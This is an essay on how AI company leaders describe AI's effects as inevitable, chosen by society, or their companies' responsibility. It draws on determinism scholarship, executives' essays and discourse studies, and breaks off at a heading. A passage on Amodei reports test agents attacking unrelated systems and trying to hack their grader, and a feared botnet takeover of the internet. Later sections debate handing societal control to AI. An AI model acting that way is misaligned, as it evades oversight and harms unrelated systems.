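# Inevitable or Chosen: How AI Developers Describe the Effects of Their Technology

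## What it means to call a technology's effects inevitable or chosen

People who run AI companies describe AI's effects on the world as something that will happen whatever anyone does, something society has to decide, or something their own company answers for. These three descriptions often appear together. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Earlier in the essay, he writes that AI's dangers "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it.

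These statements are compatible, because a person can be sure that people will go on building AI and unsure how dangerous the result will be. The remark about stopping also contains two claims, that nobody could bring a stop about ("infeasible") and that nobody should ("undesirable"). The second is worth arguing only if somebody might. The reasons Amodei gives (authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, safe AI is possible) mostly support "undesirable". Amodei adds in a parenthesis that "we would stop" if the belief that safe AI is possible ever changed, which implies that a single company can stop even if the field cannot.

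### Three framings

Framing means presenting a matter in a way that highlights some causes, actors and remedies and obscures others. It doesn't require saying anything false. If one accurate account of a flood emphasizes the rainfall and another emphasizes the permits to build in the valley, their readers may complain to different offices. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that the stories people tell about AI shape which questions they can ask, which practical judgements they can reach, and ultimately how they design, use and regulate it.

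An inevitability framing describes a technology, its pace or its effects as something no one can prevent. It emphasizes rivals and market forces, and the obvious remedy is to prepare. A collective-choice framing describes the outcome as a decision for society, governments or humanity, which points towards laws and treaties. An own-responsibility framing describes the outcome as depending on what the speaker's company does.

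Amodei's essay has all of these. Besides the remark about stopping, it outlines legislation and describes Anthropic's founding idea, a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy a careful company's practices to attract the same staff and customers. Collective choice and the speaker's own responsibility can be hard to tell apart, because speakers use "we" for both. Amodei writes of the risks, "With the right choices, we can make them very small." That "we" could mean Anthropic, the industry or everybody, and who has to answer for a failure depends on which he means.

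### What is supposed to be inevitable

Calling a technology "inevitable" is unclear unless the speaker specifies what is inevitable. The speaker may mean that somebody is bound to build the technology, that it will arrive at a certain speed, that it will spread to a certain extent, or that it will have certain effects on jobs, safety or power. People often think one of these is fixed and another is open.

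At a hearing in 1954, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, treated the building of the hydrogen bomb as fixed but its use as open. When the board asked about the bomb, he set aside its use and spoke only of development. Once the method was clear, he said, "one had to at least make the thing", and the remaining problem was what to do with it. The political theorist Langdon Winner quotes the exchange in *Autonomous Technology* (1977).

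Developers can describe the pace of AI as either inevitable or chosen. In the November essay, Amodei treats building AI as settled but its pace as adjustable, and wants the field to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he instead takes the technology's speed as given and argues that politics has to speed up. He writes that AI "is advancing at a lightning pace" and compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving walking tree, whom two hobbits struggle to rouse in time.

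In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner thought that productive technologies follow one another in a roughly fixed order, but that societies decide where to apply them. His example is interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England, but failed to spread in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

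An effect can be partly fixed and partly open. The US senator Bernie Sanders said in an October 2025 video that everybody agrees AI and robotics will transform the country, and that the disagreement is over "who will benefit from these changes and who will be hurt". The historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses the video in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) and is worried that such an ambitious and perceptive political thinker describes AI as a force acting on society from outside. But Sanders treats only the size of the change as certain. He leaves it to voters to decide who benefits, and goes on to make proposals that include a 32-hour week with no loss of pay.

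A good argument that one of these things is inevitable does little to show that the others are. Even if a competitor were certain to build whatever Anthropic declined to build, we couldn't infer from that how many people would lose their jobs, or whether those who did would still have health insurance.

### Technological determinism, strong and mild

Technological determinism makes two claims, that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner describes a naive version in which technology develops "as the sole result of an internal dynamic" and then moulds society to fit.

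In his 1977 book, Winner set out what a strong determinist has to prove: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Few thinkers have defended this openly. The anthropologist Leslie White did, picturing culture as three layers with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top. The usual objection is that climate, population, religion, markets and politics all act together on a society and on its technology, so nobody can show that technology comes first. Winner accepted the objection but thought it was too easy for critics to stop there, since railways, electrification and mass communications plainly shaped modern life.

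Heilbroner's milder version takes the two halves separately. He thought that technology does roughly follow a fixed sequence, at least in production. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Advances come in small steps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Scientists can often outline what will be possible decades ahead. What people know and what they can manufacture both limit the next step. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to fit piston to cylinder, and industrial steam technology had to wait for a metal-working trade.

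Heilbroner claimed only a prima facie case that technologies develop in a fixed order, and a fixed order is not enough to make a technology inevitable. The steam engine could not have come before metal-working, but that doesn't show that it had to be invented at all. A society that cannot skip steps can still stop or advance slowly. Heilbroner therefore restricted his thesis to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology".

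Heilbroner thought technology determines the organisation of work fairly tightly but hardly determines politics at all. A steam-driven factory needs operatives who keep strict hours and managers who supervise them. Karl Marx had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner replied that the Soviet Union had much the same machines, so Marx should have written "industrial manager". Heilbroner wrote that the computer would surely bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but that nobody could say whether it would bring the capitalist or the commissar. He called this position "soft determinism", a term he took from William James.

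Heilbroner's essay ends by arguing that determinism is a problem of a particular period, when market economies have let technical change loose while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If that is right, how inevitable a technology is depends partly on the strength of the public institutions around it, and people can strengthen those institutions.

Winner proposed to call this condition "technological drift", and Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi reindeer herders of northern Finland illustrates it. In the 1960s the herders chose to replace dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles. Roundups became faster, but the old winter herding lapsed, the animals went half wild, and herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian community split into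 classes of winners and losers. Winner's point is that nobody chose the combined result of all these individual choices to buy a snowmobile.

Historians of technology have mostly abandoned strong technological determinism, but it remains influential elsewhere. Sally Wyatt (2008) summarized this in the title of a handbook chapter, *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism*.

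### Momentum and the dilemma of control

Historians gave up technological determinism partly because the same technology took such different forms in different places. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, the historian Thomas Hughes (1991) compares the electricity supply of Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had one consolidated system, while Greater London had 65 utilities and 10 frequencies. A Londoner might toast bread, light an office and read at home on different kinds of current. London's supply was fragmented because Parliament's laws had, since 1882, protected local governments' authority over it, within boundaries that went back to the Middle Ages. British engineers and their equipment were as good as anyone's.

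Large systems do become harder to change, which Thomas Hughes called technological momentum in his 1983 study of power networks, discussed in the blog post *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). Hughes counts investment banks, university departments, regulators and public opinion as parts of an electrical system, along with turbines, and all of these come to depend on the system continuing as before. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues that after the first basic decisions, an organisation's culture excludes the alternatives and the cost of changing direction rises. For example, Americans who adopted private cars built distant suburbs and dismantled their trams, until the alternative they had passed over was no longer available.

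As a technology gains momentum, its effects become harder to prevent, so inevitability is a matter of degree and changes over time. The claim "nobody can stop this" may be false in one decade and close to true thirty years later, and it can become true because of investments that people were free not to make.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of why it is difficult to know when to control a technology. Genus and Stirling (2018) quote and discuss it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can still control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the early ignorance. A young technology can still take many shapes, and its effects become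 visible only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. The Collingridge dilemma gives opponents of controls a respectable argument at both stages, because they can call controls premature until the harms appear and then say it is too late.

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. His remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several technical options open, so that no one depends on a single technology, and preferring decisions that people can later correct. A system of many small units leaves more room for correction than one with a few very large units. These measures require less foresight than picking the right technology at the outset, but someone has to pay for the spare options while they look unnecessary.

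### Forecast, excuse and instruction

"This is inevitable" can be a forecast that something will happen. Events can then prove it right or wrong, but a forecast about human conduct may change that conduct. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium could be used to make a new kind of bomb and that Germany had stopped selling the ore. The United States went on to build the bomb, while Germany, as Zachary notes, never made a sustained effort. A claim is self-fulfilling if it becomes true, or more likely to be true, because people believe it.

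Calling a technology's effects inevitable can also be an excuse. According to a passage in the blog *for those interested in internet* (2012), which cites Wyatt's chapter, if technology follows an inexorable path, all of us can "deny responsibility for the technological choices we individually and collectively make" and ridicule anyone who questions them. But even if someone else would have done the same thing, the person who did it may still be responsible. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, recognized this in 1947. He believed that holding the new science back would only hand it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers", but he still called the moral position of its founders "not very comfortable".

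Calling an effect inevitable can also be a way of telling people to adapt to it. In a later essay that Zachary quotes, Winner describes a widespread conviction that people "must scramble to catch up" with developments beyond anyone's deliberation. If the course of technology is beyond deliberation, people cannot decide it by voting, and Dotson (2015) observes that scholars have long recognised this antidemocratic slant in determinism. But advice depends on goals as well as forecasts. An employer and a trade union could agree on exactly what AI will do to office work and draw opposite advice from it. Amodei thinks halting AI development is infeasible, but he still recommends limiting its speed.

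Each of these uses needs different evidence. The leaders' speeches and essays establish what they said, but not what they believe. Discourse analysis, the systematic study of how texts assign causes, roles and authority, can establish how common a framing is and whom it leaves out. Judging the forecast requires examining the arguments over whether anyone can stop or slow AI, and earlier technologies that people called unstoppable. The excuse is better judged by what AI companies did after accepting responsibility, and by what oil, chemical and seed companies did before them. Legislative records can show whether lawmakers adopted a framing, and experiments and surveys can show whether it changes what people believe and whom they trust.

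## What AI company leaders have said

### Altman's forecasts and proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has for years treated the arrival of far more capable AI as certain. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at intellectual work. He wrote that it could arrive "in a few thousand days" or take longer, "but I'm confident we'll get there" (quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter post *Sam Altman: "deep learning worked"*). According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, he was confident because deep learning gets better at helping people solve hard problems as it is given more computing power and data.

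Altman wrote that the road would be "paved with compute, energy, and human will", a phrase quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Tech, money and people*. Somebody has to pay for the compute, so his forecast was partly about what investors would do. Investors who believe that superintelligence is coming have a reason to fund data centres, which make it more likely to come.

By June 2025, Altman was describing the change as already under way. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Altman expected progress to keep accelerating because AI helps researchers build better AI and the money it earns pays for more data centres. He listed "whole classes of jobs going away" among the hard parts, without saying who would eliminate them. He also expected growing wealth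 to make new social policies affordable.

He left open who would have access to superintelligence and within what limits. He said developers should first solve alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably act on what people want over the long term. Then, he said, they should make superintelligence cheap and widely available, and leave users free "within broad bounds society has to decide on".

In 2026 Altman wrote much more about choices. OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April, and he compared them to the New Deal. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who objected that such large changes would not happen on their own and called the document "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht thought the industry should use its political money and lobbying skills to support the agenda.

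In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI to the electrification of rural America and wrote that a future of widely shared benefits "will not happen automatically". They were still certain about AI's capabilities, but they proposed an international organisation through which the world could act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

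The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* calls that position somewhat awkward next to the company's own goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki justify that goal by saying that alignment is a hard research problem and that they think people will need AI's help with it. But they also expect AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years, so the automated researcher they want for safety would also speed up AI progress, which they may need to slow.

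Altman divided the roles more plainly in a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, writing that the labs develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the ..." (quoted in Reece, 2026). He proposed a US-led international forum, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). AI executives had discussed the idea with heads of state at the G7 summit two weeks earlier, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

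Asked why the United States had no such rules yet, Sam Altman said he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" after he first testified in 2023, and that lawmakers had probably failed to act because the technology moved so fast, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he accepted that OpenAI helps set that speed and said that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports. He also told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that people will keep control of them, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026).

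On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also ask for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build", including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman had written in 2024 that AI was heading towards superintelligence, and two years later he still expected it to arrive but thought people could decide how capable it should become.

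The column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, which Female Invest republished, quotes Altman as saying that a few AI labs should not make the most consequential decisions about the future. The columnist replies that the labs will make those decisions anyway, because societies notice the harms of a new technology late and regulate it even later. The columnist does not sell AI but also presents the outcome as inevitable.

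### Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews of new models would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling them.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares this plan with Altman's forum and with Amodei's proposed agency, which would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration and could block a release from the first day. All three plans frame the release of a dangerous model as a collective choice, since a body outside the company decides whether it reaches the public. None of the three men calls for a broad crackdown on AI. Aviation and brokerage regulators accept that their industries exist and make them safer. The IAEA, which Altman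 chose as a model, is a partial exception because it also tries to keep states from turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Critics of all three plans fear that start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford certification.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, treats one effect of AI on people as inevitable. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he recently repeated a view he has held for over a decade, that humans will be "like pet Labradors" after superintelligence. He proposes linking brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta treated the effects as less settled in a July 2025 note, *Personal Superintelligence*. He thought that superintelligence was in sight and that the rest of the decade would probably determine whether it empowered individuals or replaced much of society.

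### Amodei on stopping and slowing

Amodei discussed whether anyone can stop or slow AI in five essays between April 2025 and November 2026, and his answer changed over that time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared AI's progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. By steering he meant choosing what to build first and how to introduce it. He also wanted research into the inner workings of AI models to stay ahead of their growing power.

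*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) was more fatalistic in tone. Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a "turbulent and inevitable" passage. In a line quoted by Quartz, he wrote, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", without saying who was handing it over. In excerpts that Lockwood posted, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive abilities behind the public's changing moods about it.

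He thought stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because other companies would continue, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian states would continue. This is the race argument, that stopping is pointless or harmful because a rival would go on. He allowed only that democracies could use some of their lead to build more carefully if export controls on chips held authoritarian states back.

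In his June essay, Amodei took AI's speed as given and called for politics to catch up. He proposed that qualified third parties test large models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and that government be able to block a model that fails. He added that stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes. At about the same time, Anthropic called for the option to pause AI development.

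In September, Amodei (2026) changed his position on pace, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's test agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

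He also wrote that he had not supported the slowdown others proposed in 2023 because he thought developers would have had no use for the time. In his view, models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two would now be valuable.

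That explains why slowing became worthwhile, but in January he had objected that rivals would not slow down. His answer was coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He conceded that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support. The only step Anthropic committed to alone was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Umoh (2026) observed in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits themselves depend on the whole industry. Slowing had become feasible in the sense that governments and rivals could make it happen together.

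Part 2, in November, gave specific time periods. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

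Amodei still regarded stopping as infeasible and still cited authoritarian rivals. Slowing can be possible if the democracies have a lead, because a one-year lead can allow some months of caution, though not a permanent halt. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

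But he rejects pausing as well as stopping, and a pause is temporary by definition. A company that puts off training its next model for six weeks has paused one part of its work. The pacing Amodei supports seems to differ from the pause he rejects mostly in how long it lasts and how much work it covers. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the slowdown Amodei has chosen is far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, pictures a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and advises stopping it. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

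### Eight sentences, coded

The table sorts eight sentences from Amodei's essays of June and November 2026 by framing, what each treats as fixed, and who is supposed to act. A hedged sentence can still count as an inevitability framing, and one sentence can have two framings. Häggström quotes the sentence on the 14-day wait in full, and Lotz does the same with the one on federal law.

| Sentence in brief | Essay | Framing | What is fixed | Who is to act |
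|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "is advancing at a lightning pace" | June | Inevitability | The pace | Nobody on the pace; politicians must catch up |
| Lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" | June | Inevitability, hedged | Possibly an effect on jobs | Nobody in this sentence |
| Release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed" | June | Collective choice | Nothing | Government |
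| How people find purpose is "to be collectively worked out by society as a whole" | June | Collective choice | Nothing | Society, with policy buying time |
| Stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" | November | Inevitability, with a value judgement | That somebody builds AI | Nobody |
| Risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by societies | November | Own responsibility and collective choice | Nothing | Developers and societies |
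| For 14 days "we will not apply that model" to improving later ones | November | Own responsibility | Nothing | Anthropic |
| A federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" | November | Collective choice | Nothing | Congress and the states |

The table does not show how often Amodei uses each framing, because the sentences were chosen to cover a range of framings. Coders could also disagree about some rows. For example, "AI is advancing at a lightning pace" could be read as simply describing the past four years. It counts as an inevitability framing mainly because Amodei goes on to ask that politics adapt to the speed.

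The sentence about job loss is the hardest to code because its meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text. Just before it, Amodei writes that lasting displacement is dangerous and that "we should do everything we can to minimize or prevent it". He describes how Anthropic helps customers find new revenue that their existing workers can bring in, which is an own-responsibility framing. He then grants "a decent possibility" that lasting job loss will happen despite these efforts, because AI broadly replicates human cognition. After that, he proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support.

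A footnote to the same sentence gives a different cause. Amodei writes there that the pace of AI may overwhelm the mechanisms that have usually created new work for people displaced by machines. If pace is the problem, job loss is not intrinsic to the technology, since the same technology introduced over thirty years might do much less damage. By late November he was drawing that conclusion himself, writing on X that developers or customers may need to slow or stop some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to job losses (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

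### The change in how executives talk about jobs

Other executives became more reassuring about jobs during 2026. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* compares their earlier and later remarks. Altman told *The Atlantic* in 2023, "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop." In 2026 he told Reuters he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level white-collar jobs AI would have eliminated by then. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in 2025 that it was important to be candid about which groups of workers AI might displace. A year later he complained that some of the public conversation was "not necessarily responsible".

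Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called AI models "fundamentally labor-replacing tools" at Davos in 2024. Early in 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. He later insisted that he had not meant jobs. Gizmodo took this as a retreat, but he did say "tasks" in the interview, and a job can survive the automation of much of its work. The Davos remark is harder to reconcile with his later view.

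Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2025 that his industry's job was to make technology "such that nobody has to program". In 2026 he warned that talk of dying professions is itself harmful. Ten years earlier, he said, forecasters had told students to avoid radiology, and now there are too few radiologists. If he is right, a forecast of job losses can help cause a shortage of workers, the opposite of what it predicted. Reassuring forecasts might also undermine themselves, since people who believe their jobs are safe have less reason to retrain or demand protection.

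Gizmodo suspects that executives changed their message because the old one was unpopular. Polls showed that Americans feared for their jobs, residents were successfully opposing new data centres, and Anthropic and OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public. Altman's explanation is that fewer jobs had disappeared than he expected. Both explanations fit the dates, and both could be true. Altman's concession covers only entry-level office jobs up to 2026, and he did not retract anything he had said about the longer run.

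Not everyone changed. In the June essay, Amodei noted that many in the industry thought AI needed "better marketing" and wrote, "I reject this framing completely." He thinks people worry about AI because they recognize that its risks are real.

### Topic and audience

Framing varies with topic, even within Amodei's June essay, where the author, date and readers are constant. Amodei treats growth in capability as a curve to extrapolate, lasting job loss as a possibility that may be impossible to prevent, and safety as something that testing and law can secure. He reverses his advice on regulation for medicine, where he worries more that regulators will delay new drugs than that they will miss important risks, and he wants faster approvals. In his 2025 essay, Altman similarly writes about progress as something that will happen and about access to superintelligence as something to decide.

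Sorting topics this way need not be evasive, since people may really have more control over the release of a model than over the number of jobs it affects. It would be more suspicious if leaders called things inevitable when they cost their own company money and a choice when they cost others money. The evidence on this is mixed. In his June essay, Amodei proposes paying for a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies", and in his November essay he says compliance with AI law should not protect companies from liability. But no leader quoted here treats building frontier models, which is their companies' business, as something society could choose not to do.

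It is much harder to tell whether framing varies with audience. Suleyman spoke of labour-replacing tools to a wealthy audience at Davos and of sub-tasks to a technology magazine, but the remarks were two years apart. Altman and Pachocki described AI's effects as a matter of choice on OpenAI's website in June, before Altman used similar language in the *Financial Times* and at the United Nations, so he did not reserve that language for governments. The date of a statement predicts its framing at least as well as the audience does.

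Investors read the public essays too. Part 2 appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it appeared. Announcing a delay therefore did not obviously frighten shareholders, although a share price can move for many reasons in one morning. To test whether leaders adjust what they say to their audience, a researcher would need statements that the same person made on the same topic, in the same weeks, to investors, legislators and the public.

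Other people also choose which quotations readers see. A journalist who wants to show a reversal will pick the most extreme remark from each period and leave out the many dull ones in between. Essays have the advantage that the author controls the whole text, but they are more carefully managed. Amodei thanks nine named people and many Anthropic staff for comments on drafts of the June essay. The essay is therefore good evidence of the position he wanted to hold in public, but weaker evidence of what he would say in private.

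### The dispute over human agency

In autumn 2026, AI company leaders began to argue about whether people would, or should, hand control of society to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would take increasing control of governments and companies. He said that not everyone in the industry thinks this is good: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." The Harvard Crimson reported the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published a version on its website, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in which Ball notes that the views are his own.

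*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) gives an example. A man who builds AI at one of the big labs told Teslo that superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point", would leave humanity permanently under the rule of an AI. He hoped the AI would be benevolent. He did not want this outcome, but he feared human extinction more. One anonymous conversation cannot establish what most people at the labs think, but it does show the reasoning Ball had in mind, in which a person accepts an outcome he dislikes because he sees no alternative.

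In early November, Altman wrote on X, "People should always be in control of the future", and added that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. He opposed a future in which humans do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. The wording recalls Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which suggested that in one possible economy, AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. On 18 November, Altman told the *New York Times* that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

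A week later Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic believed humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. That belief combines a forecast with a recommendation, and a person could hold one without the other. Mills cited remarks by Amodei that leaned this way. In February Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

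Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that giving governance to AI was "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used a week before. He distinguished governance from specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, which he had mixed views about automating. He accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and of repeating slogans like "human control". Suleyman, a rival, agreed with him about the slogans. Commercial motives are plausible for all of them. Mills reports that some AI leaders were privately frustrated with talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a public backlash.

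Amodei and Altman both reject government by AI and think it is avoidable. They have not settled which decisions count as governing. Driving a car is clearly just a task, but an AI that distributed resources according to what it thought worth rewarding, as in the economy Amodei imagined in 2024, would also be governing.

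## What discourse studies of these statements find

### How a discourse analysis works

Discourse analysts read a fixed set of texts, called a corpus, according to stated rules. They try to find out how common it is for AI leaders to call something unstoppable, and how a text makes an outcome feel settled without using a word like "inevitable". A handful of quotations can show that Altman or Amodei made such a claim, but can't answer either question.

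The analyst chooses the texts, ideally by a rule that someone else could follow, because an analyst who picks freely can find evidence for almost anything. The analyst then codes the texts, which means labelling sentences or passages with categories from a list. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, illustrates this with an invented sentence: "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind." He gives it one label for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopian future. The analyst can count the labels or use them to find passages worth reading closely.

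Much of the close reading is about grammar. The subject of a sentence shows who or what the writer treats as acting. "AI will eliminate jobs" and "employers will use AI to eliminate jobs" can describe the same events, but only the second mentions anyone who could decide otherwise. Verbs show how sure the writer is, since "will" expresses more certainty than "may" or "could". Analysts also look for what a text leaves out, such as investors, rivals or the option of not building something. Omissions are the hardest evidence to judge because every text leaves out nearly everything, so the analyst has to explain why a particular omission matters.

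Much of this research belongs to critical discourse analysis, which studies how language helps powerful people stay powerful. The linguist Norman Fairclough divided the work into three stages: describing the wording, interpreting how people produce and understand the text, and explaining its social causes and effects. Other linguists have complained since the 1990s that the method lacks rigour and that its practitioners tend to reach conclusions that match the political views they already held.

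### Talk of inevitability in two mergers

Managers were using technological determinism to win arguments well before the AI boom. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, collected nearly 250 news articles, along with speeches and press releases, about two takeovers around 2000. Qwest, a five-year-old internet company, bought the telephone company US West, and AOL bought Time Warner. Both deals had many opponents. Analysts thought Qwest and US West had incompatible technologies and cultures, and critics of the AOL deal feared it would reduce competition.

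Leonardi and Jackson read the executives' statements for three themes, namely that technology causes social change, that its course is inevitable, and that it brings progress. They found that Qwest's statements typically made technology the subject of the sentence and described it as sweeping the company along. One trustee said of fibre optics, "We can't do anything to change it." Qwest's chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said telephone customers who were not on computers "yet" would come to Qwest when they were ready, which treats their arrival as certain. AOL's Steve Case warned that change was happening "at lightning speed", sometimes faster than public policy could follow. A quarter of a century later, in June 2026, Amodei made almost the same complaint about AI and politics.

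According to Leonardi and Jackson, such talk produces "discursive closure", the communication scholar Stanley Deetz's term for suppressing a conflict by making the alternatives hard to raise. Executives can do this by describing a social arrangement as natural. They spoke of "the Internet" as a single thing that evolved by itself, although it consisted of many products, some sold by their own companies. They can also hide the values at stake. If television, telephone and computer are destined to merge, there seems little point in asking whether consumers want one company to supply all three. Or they can avoid a topic. US West's service was so poor that customers called it "US Worst", but Qwest didn't campaign on this, perhaps because it had no service record of its own.

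Leonardi and Jackson noticed a gap in the case for the AOL merger. Executives said the technologies would converge anyway, but also that convergence needed their merger. If convergence was going to happen anyway, regulators would have lost little by blocking the deal.

Leonardi and Jackson (2009), in *Technological Grounding*, returned to Qwest with nearly 150 articles and interviews with the company's public relations officials. They concluded that Qwest's leaders had made the dominance of their own company's culture over US West's look like a technical necessity. The merged company soon posted a quarterly loss of $3.3 billion and had cut nearly 12,800 jobs by the end of 2001. Nacchio was broadly right about the internet, but that didn't make this merger a good idea. Leonardi (2008), in *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, argued more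 generally that deterministic talk makes the relationship between a technology and a culture look fixed when it is open.

It is less clear whether the talk closed the debate. Both mergers went through, but they might have done so anyway. The 2004 study covers what officials said in public, not whether shareholders or regulators believed them.

### Four moves in two essays

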